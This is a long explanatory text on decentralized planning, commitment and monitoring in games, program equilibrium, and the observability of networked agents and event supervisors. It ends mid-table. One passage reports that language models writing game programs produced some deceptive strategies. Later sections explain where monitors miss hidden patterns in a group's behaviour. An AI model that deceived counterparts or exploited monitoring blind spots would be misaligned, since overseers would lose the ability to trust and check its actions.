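In the tiling task, neither robot can see how the two squares relate. The conference paper shows that, for three or more agents, planning is no easier when nothing is hidden from the team as a whole. The proof adds a third agent that sees the full state but has only one action, which changes nothing. The team now jointly observes everything, but Red and Blue know no more than before.

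This left the case of two agents open, because every part of the state would have to be visible to either Red or Blue. The journal version proves that the two-agent Dec-MDP is also NEXP-complete. It reorders the task so that each robot learns its square and names a tile before the robots repeat their squares to the referee, digit by digit. The referee uses these digits to check whether the squares were equal or adjacent. Both robots can see the result, but by then they can't change their answers.

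The referee also needs to stop the robots from lying about their squares. Before the questions begin, the referee picks one digit of each robot's square at random, and later deducts a point if the robot misstates it. Red can see which of Blue's digits the referee is checking, and Blue can see which of Red's, so between them they observe the whole state. But neither robot knows which of its own digits the referee is checking, so any lie might lose the team a point.

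The full state of a Dec-MDP is always distributed knowledge, since anyone with both robots' observations could work it out. This doesn't help the robots during the task because neither can act on the other's observations.

### Communication and easier teams

Messages would let the robots pool their observations. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, consider a team whose pooled observations reveal the full state. If messages are free, immediate and complete, the robots should share all their observations at every step. Planning for them is then P-complete, as it is for one agent that sees the full state. If the pooled observations still left part of the state hidden, the team would be like one agent that sees only part of the state, so planning would be in PSPACE.

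If messages have a cost, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is without communication, because the cost may be so high that the best policy is never to send any, and the engineer would still have to find the best policies for silent robots. Goldman and Zilberstein also show that if every message costs the same and both robots report whenever either starts an exchange, they can't do better than report their latest observations. If longer messages cost more, the robots may do better to send less, such as one coordinate of a position instead of both.

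Sharing information at intervals helps less than expected. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for agents that share state information every K steps. The number of states it must handle grows doubly exponentially with K, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Planning also becomes easier if the agents hardly affect each other. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots on a grid that want to meet but can't see each other. Each knows its own position, and neither can affect where the other goes or what it observes. In such a Dec-MDP, each robot's best action depends only on its current position and the time, so its policy can be much shorter. With two possible observations and 20 steps, a policy based on full histories must cover 1,048,575 cases, compared with 39 for one based on the latest observation and the time.

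This brings the problem down from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If there is only one place to meet and every move costs the same, it becomes P-complete, because each robot can plan its own quickest route. It remains P-complete with several meeting places if neither robot ever gains by changing its destination on the way. A shared goal without the independence does not make the problem easier. The independence is easy to lose. If both robots can push the same obstacle, for example, one robot's move may depend on what the other does. Red and Blue would lose it whenever one blocked the other's aisle.

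### Planning from common information

Many teams share only some of their information. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a method for planning based on the information that every member has.

Suppose a loudspeaker tells two robots whether an order is urgent, and each robot's own sensor shows whether its aisle is clear. Each robot then goes or waits. A robot's policy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of announcement and sensor reading, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies for each robot and 16² = 256 pairs of policies.

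An imaginary coordinator hears the announcement but can't see either sensor. The coordinator can't sensibly tell Red to go, because Red's aisle might be blocked, but can give Red a rule, such as "go if your aisle is clear and wait if it isn't". Nayyar and colleagues call this rule a *prescription*. Each robot has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair separately for urgent and ordinary orders, and so has to evaluate 32 pairs instead of 256.

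For a task with many steps, the method works as follows:

1. Divide each agent's information into the common part, which all the agents have and remember, and the private part.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information and gives each agent a prescription at every step.
3. Treat the coordinator as a single partly informed agent. What it can't see is the physical state and the agents' private information, and its actions are the prescriptions. The coordinator's belief is the *common information state*.
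4. Find the best prescriptions for each possible belief, working backwards from the last step.
5. Let each agent work out its own prescription and apply it to its private information. Since the prescriptions depend only on common information, every agent gets the same result, and no real coordinator is necessary.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy has a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so the best coordinator strategy does as well as the best joint policy. The method also resolves the engineer's dilemma, because the shared summary contains only what both robots know, but the prescriptions still let each robot use its own sensors.

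The method applies to agents that share everything after a fixed delay, share at regular intervals, or share only their actions. It helps less when more information stays private. With three actions and eight possible values of its private information, an agent has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible prescriptions at each step. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator learns nothing during the task and has to plan for every private history, so the original difficulty remains.

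*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes another exact translation of a Dec-POMDP into a problem for one decision-maker. The translation requires the transition probabilities and the observation function, so it suits an engineer with a complete model better than agents that must learn from experience.

### Actions as signals

When actions are public, the coordinator can learn private information from them. If Red's prescription was to go when its aisle was clear, and everyone sees Red wait, everyone knows Red's aisle is blocked. The best policies may even have an agent act partly to inform the others.

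Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication. For example, two robots might agree in advance to meet at one place if the first sees the second in a certain location, and at another place otherwise. The second robot can tell the first where to go by choosing where to stand. Planning for a Dec-POMDP therefore already includes deciding what to communicate and when. Goldman and Zilberstein show that any Dec-MDP in which agents send their observations as messages can be rewritten as one in which they communicate only through actions.

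The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen gave a famous example in 1968. Suppose two agents, Red and Blue, want to move a cart on a track to the zero mark. Red knows exactly where the cart is and pushes first, but there is a penalty for its push. Blue then pushes without penalty, but it reads the cart's new position from a noisy sensor and gets no message from Red. The starting position and the sensor noise both follow normal distributions. The penalties grow with the square of the distance Red pushes the cart and the square of the cart's final distance from zero.

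If a single controller with a perfect memory faced a problem of this kind, a linear rule would be best, meaning a push in fixed proportion to the estimated distance from zero. Witsenhausen's *counterexample* shows that this can fail for two controllers with separate observations. Let the starting position have a standard deviation of 5 and the sensor noise a standard deviation of 1, and let the cost be

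0.04 × (Red's push)² + (final distance from zero)².

The best linear rules have Red push the cart either about 4% or about 96% of the way to zero, and both give an average cost of about 0.96. The average cost falls to about 0.40 if Red instead pushes the cart to +5 when it starts on the positive side and to −5 when it starts on the negative side, even though this sometimes moves the cart away from zero. Red's push now also signals the cart's position to Blue. Blue's sensor will almost always show something close to one of these two points, so Blue knows how far to push.

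*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that the cost would be zero if Blue also received Red's reading, because Red could leave the cart alone and Blue would push it exactly to zero. The whole cost therefore comes from the separate observations. Nobody has found a formula for the best policy, even with only two controllers. Signalling of this kind is not always worthwhile. Numerical results in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) confirm that linear rules are best for some costs and noise levels and worse than nonlinear ones for others.

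Zhu and Başar study longer chains of controllers, in which each controller sees only a noisy reading of where the previous one left the cart. A controller in the middle has to interpret the signal it receives, then use a single push both to move the cart and to signal the next controller.

### What worst-case results leave open

The complexity results describe the hardest problems of a given size. The proof builds these problems from tiling puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect a warehouse planning problem to resemble them. Accepting a nearly optimal policy does not avoid the worst case, since Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best joint policy of a Dec-MDP remains in NEXP. That result also describes only the worst case, so it does not show that typical problems are hard to solve approximately.

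Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, give up the guarantee of an optimal policy to plan over longer horizons. Their agents remember only recent observations, and the algorithm groups similar memories together. It outperformed the best earlier methods on several benchmark problems. Koops and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the reward any policy could achieve, by assuming that the agents occasionally learn the full state. Extra information can't make the best plan worse, so the true optimum can't be above this limit. If a policy scores 95 and the limit is 100, an engineer knows that no policy can beat it by more than 5, even if the best policy is unknown.

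Other methods take advantage of a team's structure. If many robots are interchangeable, only the number following each policy matters. Ten robots can choose among three policies in 59,049 ways, but there are only 66 different sets of counts. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) uses this kind of counting to keep planning tractable as the number of agents grows.

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) combines the common-information approach with limited memory, and covers agents with different rewards as well as teams. For several standard ways of sharing information, and under further assumptions about the environment, it shows how to find approximate solutions in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. An engineer who can choose what the robots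 share may therefore be able to simplify their planning problem.

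## Game theory and its tests: commitment and cooperation when rivals see imperfectly

Extra information can't make a team's best plan worse, but among rivals it can hurt the one who gets it. A firm that knows its competitor is watching may act differently, and this can leave the competitor worse off than if it had seen nothing.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose two firms sell the same product. One of them, the leader, chooses its output before the other, the follower. Each has two options, C and S, which take their names from the economists Antoine Augustin Cournot and Heinrich von Stackelberg. C is an ordinary output for either firm. S is a large output for the leader and a small one for the follower. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, used an example with the following profits, the leader's first:

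| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's choice, the leader should play C, which earns it 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it also plays C, and both earn 4. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither firm could gain by changing its policy alone.

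If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, its best reply to S is S, which earns it 2 instead of 1, and its best reply to C is C. The leader therefore earns 5 from S and 4 from C, so it plays S. Being able to commit to S in full view raises the leader's profit by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2.

The follower loses by being able to observe. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain that the follower is harmed because the leader knows the follower is informed. A follower who could look in secret would lose nothing, because the leader would still play C. People do not find it obvious that observing can hurt them. In a bargaining experiment by Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves*, a player could commit to not seeing the other player's demand. Subjects took a long time to learn to do this.

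### One error in a hundred

Bagwell asked what happens if the follower's view is slightly unreliable. Suppose the follower receives a signal, s or c, that matches the leader's action 99% of the time, and that, for now, neither firm randomises.

There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. The follower would expect S, attribute any c signal to the 1% error, and play S anyway, so the leader could switch to C and earn 6. If the leader plays C, the follower plays C and treats any s signal as an error, so the leader gains nothing by switching. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore the one in which both play C. The leader earns 4, as if the follower had no signal at all, and the argument works for any error rate above zero.

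The outcome of the email game also depended on a small imperfection, but there the players could never be sure enough of each other. Here the follower is already certain what the leader did, so it ignores its signal.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out chance. Suppose the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A signal of c then has two explanations:

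- The leader played S and the signal was wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
- The leader played C and the signal was right, with probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

These are equally likely, so after c the follower expects 2.5 from either action and is willing to randomise. After s, the leader has almost certainly played S, so the follower plays S.

The leader will randomise only if S and C earn it the same. Writing y for the probability that the follower plays S after c, the leader's expected profits are

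from S: 3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01y)

from C: 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99y).

The leader's expected payoffs from S and C are equal when y = 0.96/1.96, or about 0.49, and both are then about 4.99. The leader keeps nearly all of its advantage because it occasionally plays C, which gives the follower a reason to respond to the signal. In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time and earns about 4.01.

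Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of this game at different levels of signal accuracy. The one that favours the leader exists whenever the signal is right at least 75% of the time. By the formulas above, the leader earns about 4.88 at 90% accuracy and 4.50 at 75%. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in larger groups too, for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome that players could reach with perfect observation remains approximately available when observation is slightly noisy.

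So the theory allows both answers, and the dispute is over which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria selects the one close to full commitment. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite a paper by Oechssler and Schlag in which almost every process of learning or evolution considered leads both firms to play C instead. The randomising equilibrium is also weak, as such equilibria commonly are, because the leader earns the same from S and C and so has no positive reason to mix them in exactly the right proportions.

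Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think this problem is unlikely to arise in practice. A follower ignores its signal only if it has nothing to learn from it, and real followers are seldom certain of a leader's costs, beliefs or rationality.

The type of imperfection matters as well. Suppose the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly with some known probability and otherwise sees nothing. With Bagwell's payoffs, the leader commits to S and earns 5 whenever that probability is more than one half, and neither player has to randomise. A leader who switched to C would earn 4 if the follower saw it and 6 if not, an average below 5 at those probabilities. A view blocked 40% of the time can therefore support a commitment that a signal with 1% errors cannot, because the follower cannot dismiss a C it has seen as an error.

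### The game in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the prediction on students in Berlin. They used similar payoffs in German marks, with the leader earning 4.80 if both played S and 3.20 if both played C. Forty students took part in each of three treatments, in which the signal was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. Each student kept one role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

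The leader put a written choice in an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn to decide whether the follower would see a true signal. In the 10% treatment, chips 91 to 100 meant a false one. The experimenters wrote the signal on the outside and sealed the envelope, and the follower wrote a reply before opening it. Because play in the 10% treatment was still changing after five rounds, Huck and Müller ran another session with 22 students and ten rounds.

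| Treatment | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, last round | Both played S, all rounds | Both played C, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% noise | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10% noise, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10% noise, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

Bagwell's prediction fits only the first round with 10% noise, when most leaders played C. After that, leaders moved towards S. Followers should have learned to disregard the signal and play C, but in the noisy treatments they played C only 16 of the 212 times they received an s. Most treated the signal as accurate, and leaders learned to rely on this.

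Oddly, leaders stuck to S slightly less often when the follower saw everything. Huck and Müller suspect that several students who understood the game by the second round got bored and switched to C.

The experiment is good evidence that a little noise does not destroy a leader's advantage among people who have had some practice. It is much weaker evidence that they were playing the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens describe. That equilibrium depends on what followers do after seeing a c, and followers rarely saw one they had reason to doubt. In the 1% treatment, only one signal in a hundred was wrong. The experiment also allowed only two outputs, so it can't show what happens when a leader can commit a little or a lot. Huck and Müller expected that play might then settle somewhere in between.

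### Paying for a look

A follower may be able to see the leader's move perfectly but have to pay to do so, as a firm does when it hires an analyst to study a competitor. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01 in Bagwell's game. If the leader never randomises, the follower already knows what it would see, so it never looks. The leader then plays C because the follower won't see its move.

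If the leader plays C 1% of the time, looking has a 1% chance of raising the follower's profit from 3 to 4, so the expected gain of 0.01 exactly equals the cost of looking. The follower can then look half the time and otherwise play S without looking. The leader earns 5 from S. From C, it earns 4 if the follower looks and 6 if not, which also averages 5. In this equilibrium, the leader keeps its whole advantage, and it can do so for any cost of looking up to 0.5.

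This works less well when the leader can choose from a continuous range of actions. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies two lobbies that spend money to win a favourable law. Whatever the follower's policy, exactly one level of spending is best for the leader, so the leader has no reason to randomise. The follower can calculate that level without looking, and even the smallest cost of observation removes the leader's advantage in every equilibrium. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds the same in many standard models of competition, though the advantage returns if players are less than fully rational.

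Morgan and Várdy contrast the lobbies with long jumpers. The second jumper can find out how far the first one jumped, but not how hard the first one tried. Because distance depends partly on luck, the result is informative even if the effort is perfectly predictable. The second jumper will pay a small price to learn it, and the first jumper keeps the benefit of going first. Chance affects only what the follower sees in Bagwell's game, but in the long jump it also affects the distance the follower has to beat.

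Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in a 2004 laboratory experiment by Morgan and Várdy, leaders kept their advantage when followers could observe their move for a small cost and lost it when the cost was large.

### Cooperation that depends on a threat

When rivals meet repeatedly, each can base its next action on what it saw of the other's last one. The threat of later punishment can then sustain cooperation that would be impossible in a single meeting. How well this works depends on what players observe of each other's actions, which game theorists call *monitoring*.

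Suppose two fishing companies sell at the same auction. Every morning, each lands a small or a large catch. If both land small catches, the price stays high and each earns 3. If both land large ones, each earns 1. If only one lands a large catch, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. On any single day, a company earns more from the large catch whatever the other does, so both would land large catches and earn 1. But suppose there is a 90% chance after each day that the market opens again, so it opens for ten days on average.

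Under *perfect monitoring*, each company sees the other's catch. Both can land small catches until either lands a large one, then land large catches from then on. A company earns 30 on average if it sticks to this, but only 14 in total if it cheats on the first day, because it earns 5 that day and 1 a day afterwards. Neither company therefore cheats.

Under *public monitoring*, both companies see the same imperfect signal. Suppose they see only the auction price. When both catches are small, weak demand still makes the price low on 10% of days. When one company cheats, the price is low on 50% of days. If the companies ignore low prices, cheating is profitable. If they respond to the first low price by landing large catches forever, they deter cheating, but a day of weak demand eventually ends their cooperation, and their average earnings fall from 30 to 20.5. They do better with a temporary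 punishment, after which they start afresh. Four days is slightly too short to deter cheating, but five days is enough and leaves each company with average earnings of 24.6.

Green and Porter (1984) analysed firms in this position in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Their firms observe only the market price and start a price war of fixed length when it falls below a trigger level. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so every price war punishes firms that did nothing wrong, and they all know it. The price wars are still necessary, because each firm would start to cheat if low prices went unpunished. An outsider who sees a price war therefore can't conclude that the firms have stopped colluding.

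Bagwell's follower was also certain that the leader had kept to its policy, so it ignored the signal. The firms can respond to their signal because each does better by punishing once the others have begun. If the other company lands a large catch, the best reply is to land one too. The price is also public, so both companies know that the punishment starts tomorrow.

### When each rival sees something different

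Under *private monitoring*, each player gets its own signal. Suppose the fishing companies leave the auction and sell to separate groups of restaurants, and each sees only the price its own customers pay. If both land small catches and their bad days are independent, exactly one company gets a low price on 18% of days, and both do on 1%.

A company that sees a low price must decide whether to punish the other. If it believes the other is cooperating, it should attribute the low price to its own customers, and there is a 90% chance that the other had a normal day and is planning a small catch tomorrow. Starting a punishment would probably look like cheating to the other company and could end a profitable arrangement, so the company may prefer not to punish. If both always reason this way, cheating has no consequences. The companies also face the generals' difficulty, since neither knows what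 the other saw, and it is not common knowledge that a punishment is due.

Even so, game theorists have proved that cooperation is possible under poor monitoring. The *folk theorems*, so called because the idea circulated before anyone published it, concern any combination of average payoffs that the players could jointly produce and that gives each player more than the others could force it down to. If the players care enough about the future, some equilibrium of the repeated game achieves those payoffs or comes as close as one likes. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) reports that such theorems hold in almost all models of repeated games, including those with private signals.

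The theorem on public signals by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) requires signals that are rich enough. The auction price is too crude, because it may suggest that someone landed too much but not who. The companies can therefore respond only by punishing both, which wastes money. If the signal pointed to one company, its rival could land more for a while and would gain most of what the suspect lost.

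When players receive private signals, one remedy is to let them talk. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024) studies games in which every player sends a public message after each round. The companies could each announce the price they received and base their punishments on the announcements, which both hear.

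Players might lie in their messages. An earlier solution by Kandori and Matsushima makes each player's future payoff independent of its own message, so a player gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. McLean and colleagues instead require that any deviation that affects the outcome, whether in an action or a message, lower the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. They identify conditions under which a folk theorem still holds. Roughly, it must be possible to detect statistically from the combined messages that somebody deviated, and to distinguish one player's deviations from another's. Without communication, proofs for private monitoring usually rely on players who are indifferent between their options, which makes the resulting cooperation look fragile.

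A folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that players will find it. It also shows that outcomes worse for everyone than repeating the single-round equilibrium can be equilibria, so it predicts very little by itself.

### Crowds

Punishment depends on someone noticing. If 10,000 boats sell at one auction, a single large catch has almost no effect on the price. Pai and colleagues turn this observation into a bound, using a condition called *differential privacy* that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases. Let **a** and **a′** be two lists of everyone's actions that differ in only one player's action, and let E be any set of possible signals. The monitoring satisfies the condition if, for all such lists and sets,

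P(E | **a**) ≤ e^ε × P(E | **a′**) + γ.

When ε and γ are both close to zero, the signals are about equally likely whichever action any one player takes.

Now let payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the weight that players give to the next round relative to this one. Pai and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium based on public signals, no player could gain more in a single round, by switching to its best action, than

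η = δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

A player forgoes its best action today only if it expects that action to make its future worse. An action that barely changes the signals has little effect on that expected future. With δ = 0.9, the future is worth at most nine times the best possible payoff in one round, so a player will forgo at most 9(ε + γ) today.

Suppose that each day an inspector publishes the catches of 10 boats picked at random from the 10,000. Publishing the actions of k players out of n satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and γ = k/n, which here is 0.001. No skipper would then give up more than 0.009 for the sake of cooperation. If a large catch brings in an extra 0.1, the inspector would have to publish the catches of at least 112 boats a day before punishment could deter it. Even that may not be enough, since the theorem gives only an upper limit on what punishment can do.

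When the signals are private, a similar bound holds, but the behaviour in each round is an approximate *correlated equilibrium*. This means no player could gain much by switching actions, given what it can infer about the others from its private signals.

The result is consistent with the folk theorems, which concern a fixed number of players as they become more patient. Pai and colleagues instead hold patience fixed and increase the number of players. With δ = 0.999, the multiplier would be 999 instead of 9, and ten inspections a day would no longer rule out cooperation.

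Pai and colleagues apply the bound to a version of Green and Porter's model with many firms. Each firm sees only a noisy market price, and as the number of firms grows, each firm's influence on that price shrinks towards zero. Collusion then becomes impossible even though the firms meet forever, which is good for the fishing companies' customers. The bound also rules out equilibria in which players threaten each other into outcomes worse than the one-round equilibrium. The bound stops applying if everyone can see every boat's catch, because a single skipper's action then changes the signal completely.

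### Reading the other player's policy

So far, the players have observed each other's actions or the effects of those actions. A computer program can also read the other player's policy itself. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a game in which each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses an action.

Suppose the fishing companies meet only once and each submits a program. One possible program compares the two texts and chooses a small catch if they are identical and a large one otherwise. If both companies submit it, each earns 3. If only one does, the other faces a large catch and earns at most 1. The companies can therefore cooperate in a single meeting without any later punishment. Tennenholtz generalises this into a counterpart of the folk theorem, in which the threat is part of the program.

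Comparing texts is a brittle way to cooperate, since one extra space in the other program triggers the threat. Later work looks at what the programs do instead. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that doesn't need proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one ends in an outright "cooperate", which is copied back through the chain. A program that always lands the large catch earns 1.2 on average against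 this program, compared with 3 for one that cooperates.

Language models can now write programs for games of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict what a given program will do, and had them submit programs for repeated games in which the other side could read the code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive, so open code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

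These results also assume that the program a player shows is the one that will run. A short script can satisfy this assumption if both sides trust the computer that runs it. A language model that chooses its actions directly is harder to inspect, because its policy depends on billions of weights and on whatever text it has received. When two models exchange scripts, each can inspect the other's script but not the policy that produced it.

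### Danish concrete

Better observation helps rivals cooperate, which may harm their customers. If the two fishing companies could see each other's catches instead of just the auction price, each would earn 30 instead of 24.6, and restaurants would pay high prices more often.

Something similar may have happened in the Danish market for ready-mixed concrete. Firms gave confidential discounts, so list prices were a poor guide to what buyers paid. In 1993 the competition authority, hoping that openness would help buyers, began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. Average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997).

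Albæk and colleagues consider whether stronger demand for concrete or a shortage of plant capacity could explain the increase. They find that neither explains much of it, and conclude that publication probably weakened competition. Before 1993, a firm could win a customer with a secret discount and hope that its rivals wouldn't find out. Afterwards, rivals could read about the discount and match it, so the firm had less to gain by offering one.

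Publication could also have raised prices without collusion among the sellers. A firm that publicly gives one builder a large discount can expect other builders to ask for the same, which makes the discount more expensive. The price increase alone doesn't show whether this or collusion was the cause, and a before-and-after comparison in one industry can't rule out every other cause.

Either way, the trouble came from prices that readers could trace to a particular firm. An authority that published only regional averages would give buyers a rough guide while hiding individual discounts. But with two or three sellers in a region, a firm that knew its own price and everyone's market share could still infer a good deal about the others' prices.

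## Mathematics of the outside observer: when joint behaviour can be reconstructed

A Danish concrete firm could have worked out a single rival's price from a regional average, but not the separate prices of two rivals, because many pairs of prices give the same average. An overseer who watches only part of a group has the same problem. For some kinds of system, engineers can work out in advance whether a partial record will be enough to reconstruct the behaviour of the whole group.

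### Three robots in a line

Suppose Red, Blue and Green stand in a line, and each holds an estimate of the day's orders. Blue, in the middle, communicates with both of the others, who communicate only with Blue. Every minute, each robot moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards each neighbour's. If the current estimates are r, b and g, the next ones are

Red: ¾r + ¼b

Blue: ¼r + ½b + ¼g

Green: ¼b + ¾g.

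If they start at 80, 50 and 20, the next estimates are 72.5, 50 and 27.5. Blue stays at 50 forever because Red and Green pull it equally in opposite directions. Blue also stays at 50 if all three start there, so an observer who reads only Blue's estimate gets the same record in both cases.

The two starting points differ by 30 times the pattern (1, 0, −1). This pattern keeps its shape as the robots average, shrinking to three quarters of its size every minute, and it is always zero at Blue. The control-theory test looks for patterns of this kind. Let A be the matrix that turns the current state into the next one, and let C be the matrix that picks out what the observer reads. The system is unobservable if and only if some pattern v, not zero everywhere, satisfies

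A v = λ v and C v = 0.

The first equation means that v keeps its shape and is only scaled by a factor λ, so v is an *eigenvector* and λ is its *eigenvalue*. The second means that v is zero at every point the observer reads. Together, the equations mean that adding any amount of v to the starting state leaves the record unchanged.

The robots' other two patterns are (1, 1, 1), which never shrinks, and (1, −2, 1), which shrinks to a quarter of its size every minute. Blue's entry is nonzero in both, so an observer of Blue can work out the sum of Red's and Green's estimates, but not their difference.

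All three patterns are nonzero at Red, so an observer of Red can recover every agent's estimates. Red's first three estimates are 80, 72.5 and 66.875. Since Red's second estimate is ¾ of its first plus ¼ of Blue's, Blue started at 4 × 72.5 − 3 × 80 = 50. In the same way, Blue's second estimate was 4 × 66.875 − 3 × 72.5 = 50. Blue's rule then gives Green's starting estimate as 4 × 50 − 2 × 50 − 80 = 20.

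This works only if the readings are accurate. If the observer rounds them to 80, 73 and 67, the same calculation puts Green at 12 instead of 20. Further readings help average out the errors, but each one contains less information about the start than the last because the robots' estimates are converging.

### Where to place a monitor

Blue is the worst of the three robots to monitor, even though all the information passes through it, because the line looks the same in both directions from there. In *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs*, Parlangeli and Notarstefano (2011) worked out which agents are enough to watch when any number of them average with their neighbours in a line or a ring. In a line, an observer can always recover the whole state from either end, but never from the exact centre. If the number of agents is a power of two, every position in the line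 works.

Adding a monitor doesn't always help. In a line of six agents, watching either the second or the fifth is not enough, and watching both is no better, because the pattern (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1) is zero at both. Watching the third agent alone is enough. In a line of 15, the second and third agents are each insufficient, but together they reveal everything because a different set of patterns is zero at each. This illustrates Mahran's result that a new monitor must separate cases that the existing ones cannot.

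In a ring, observing a single agent is not enough to reconstruct the joint behaviour, because opposite differences in its two neighbours can cancel out. Any two adjacent agents are enough, but two that are further apart may not be. In a ring of six, only adjacent pairs are enough.

*Observability of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Relative Measurements* (2024) relates the problem to symmetry in networks of other shapes. It also shows that observing a single agent is not enough if two different patterns shrink at the same rate, because some mixture of the two cancels out at whichever agent the observer chooses. Looking for symmetry on a floor plan won't find every blind spot, because the line of six is not symmetric around its second agent, yet an observer watching that agent still misses a pattern.

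Parlangeli and Notarstefano note that an observer can reconstruct the whole state of these networks from a set of agents exactly when someone controlling those agents could steer the network into any state. A monitor at the end of the line would therefore be valuable both to an overseer who wants to intervene and to an attacker who takes it over.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the averaging rule and the network, that both stay fixed, and that every robot follows the rule. Any three readings of Red fit exactly one starting state, so an observer who stops after three cannot detect that Green is ignoring the rule. A fourth reading may not fit that state, which would show that something is wrong but not necessarily what.

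### Supervisors who see different events

Many systems change in distinct steps, such as a gate opening or a message arriving, and averaging models them poorly. Engineers describe these as *discrete-event systems*, with a finite set of states and a list of the events that can move the system from one state to another. Each observer sees only some kinds of event.

Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, asked when several such observers can enforce a rule about the whole system. Their observers are supervisors that can block certain events but can't make any event happen. An event goes ahead unless a supervisor that can block it does so.

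Suppose a loading bay has a north gate, a south gate and an outer door for trucks. At most one forklift enters through each gate during a shift, and it stays until the shift ends. One supervisor sees only the north gate and the other sees only the south gate, but either can lock the outer door. If the door must stay shut once any forklift is in the bay, each supervisor can lock it after seeing a forklift enter, because at least one of them knows whenever the door must be locked.

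Now suppose there is room for a truck and one forklift, so the door must stay shut only if forklifts have entered through both gates. After a forklift comes through the north gate, the north supervisor can't tell whether another has come through the south gate. Locking the door might keep out a truck that could enter safely, and leaving it unlocked might cause a collision. The south supervisor has the same problem.

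The first rule is *co-observable* and the second is not. A rule is co-observable if, whenever a preventable event would break it, at least one supervisor able to prevent that event can tell from its own observations that the event must not happen. In *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, Rudie and Willems (1993) restate the theorem that supervisors can allow exactly the permitted behaviour if and only if the rule is co-observable and *controllable*, meaning that no event outside the supervisors' control can break it.

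If the warehouse manager doesn't mind turning away some trucks unnecessarily, the supervisors can enforce the second rule, though not exactly, by locking the door whenever either sees a forklift. Alternatively, if the north supervisor sent the south one a message about every forklift, the south supervisor would know when to lock the door.

For two supervisors, Rudie and Willems give a polynomial-time method for checking co-observability, provided the system only has to avoid forbidden events and doesn't also have to be able to finish its tasks. But even when the check succeeds, no polynomial-time method can always construct the supervisors. If the number of supervisors can grow, the check itself becomes hard, and *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) puts it in the same class of difficulty as planning for one partly informed agent.

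### How to combine the reports

The second door rule fails only because either supervisor can lock the door alone. If the door locks only when both supervisors ask, each can ask after seeing a forklift, and the door will be locked exactly when both forklifts are inside. The rules the supervisors can enforce therefore depend on both what they see and how the system combines their requests.

Suppose each supervisor reports only whether a forklift has come through its gate:

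| When the door must stay shut | Combination that works |
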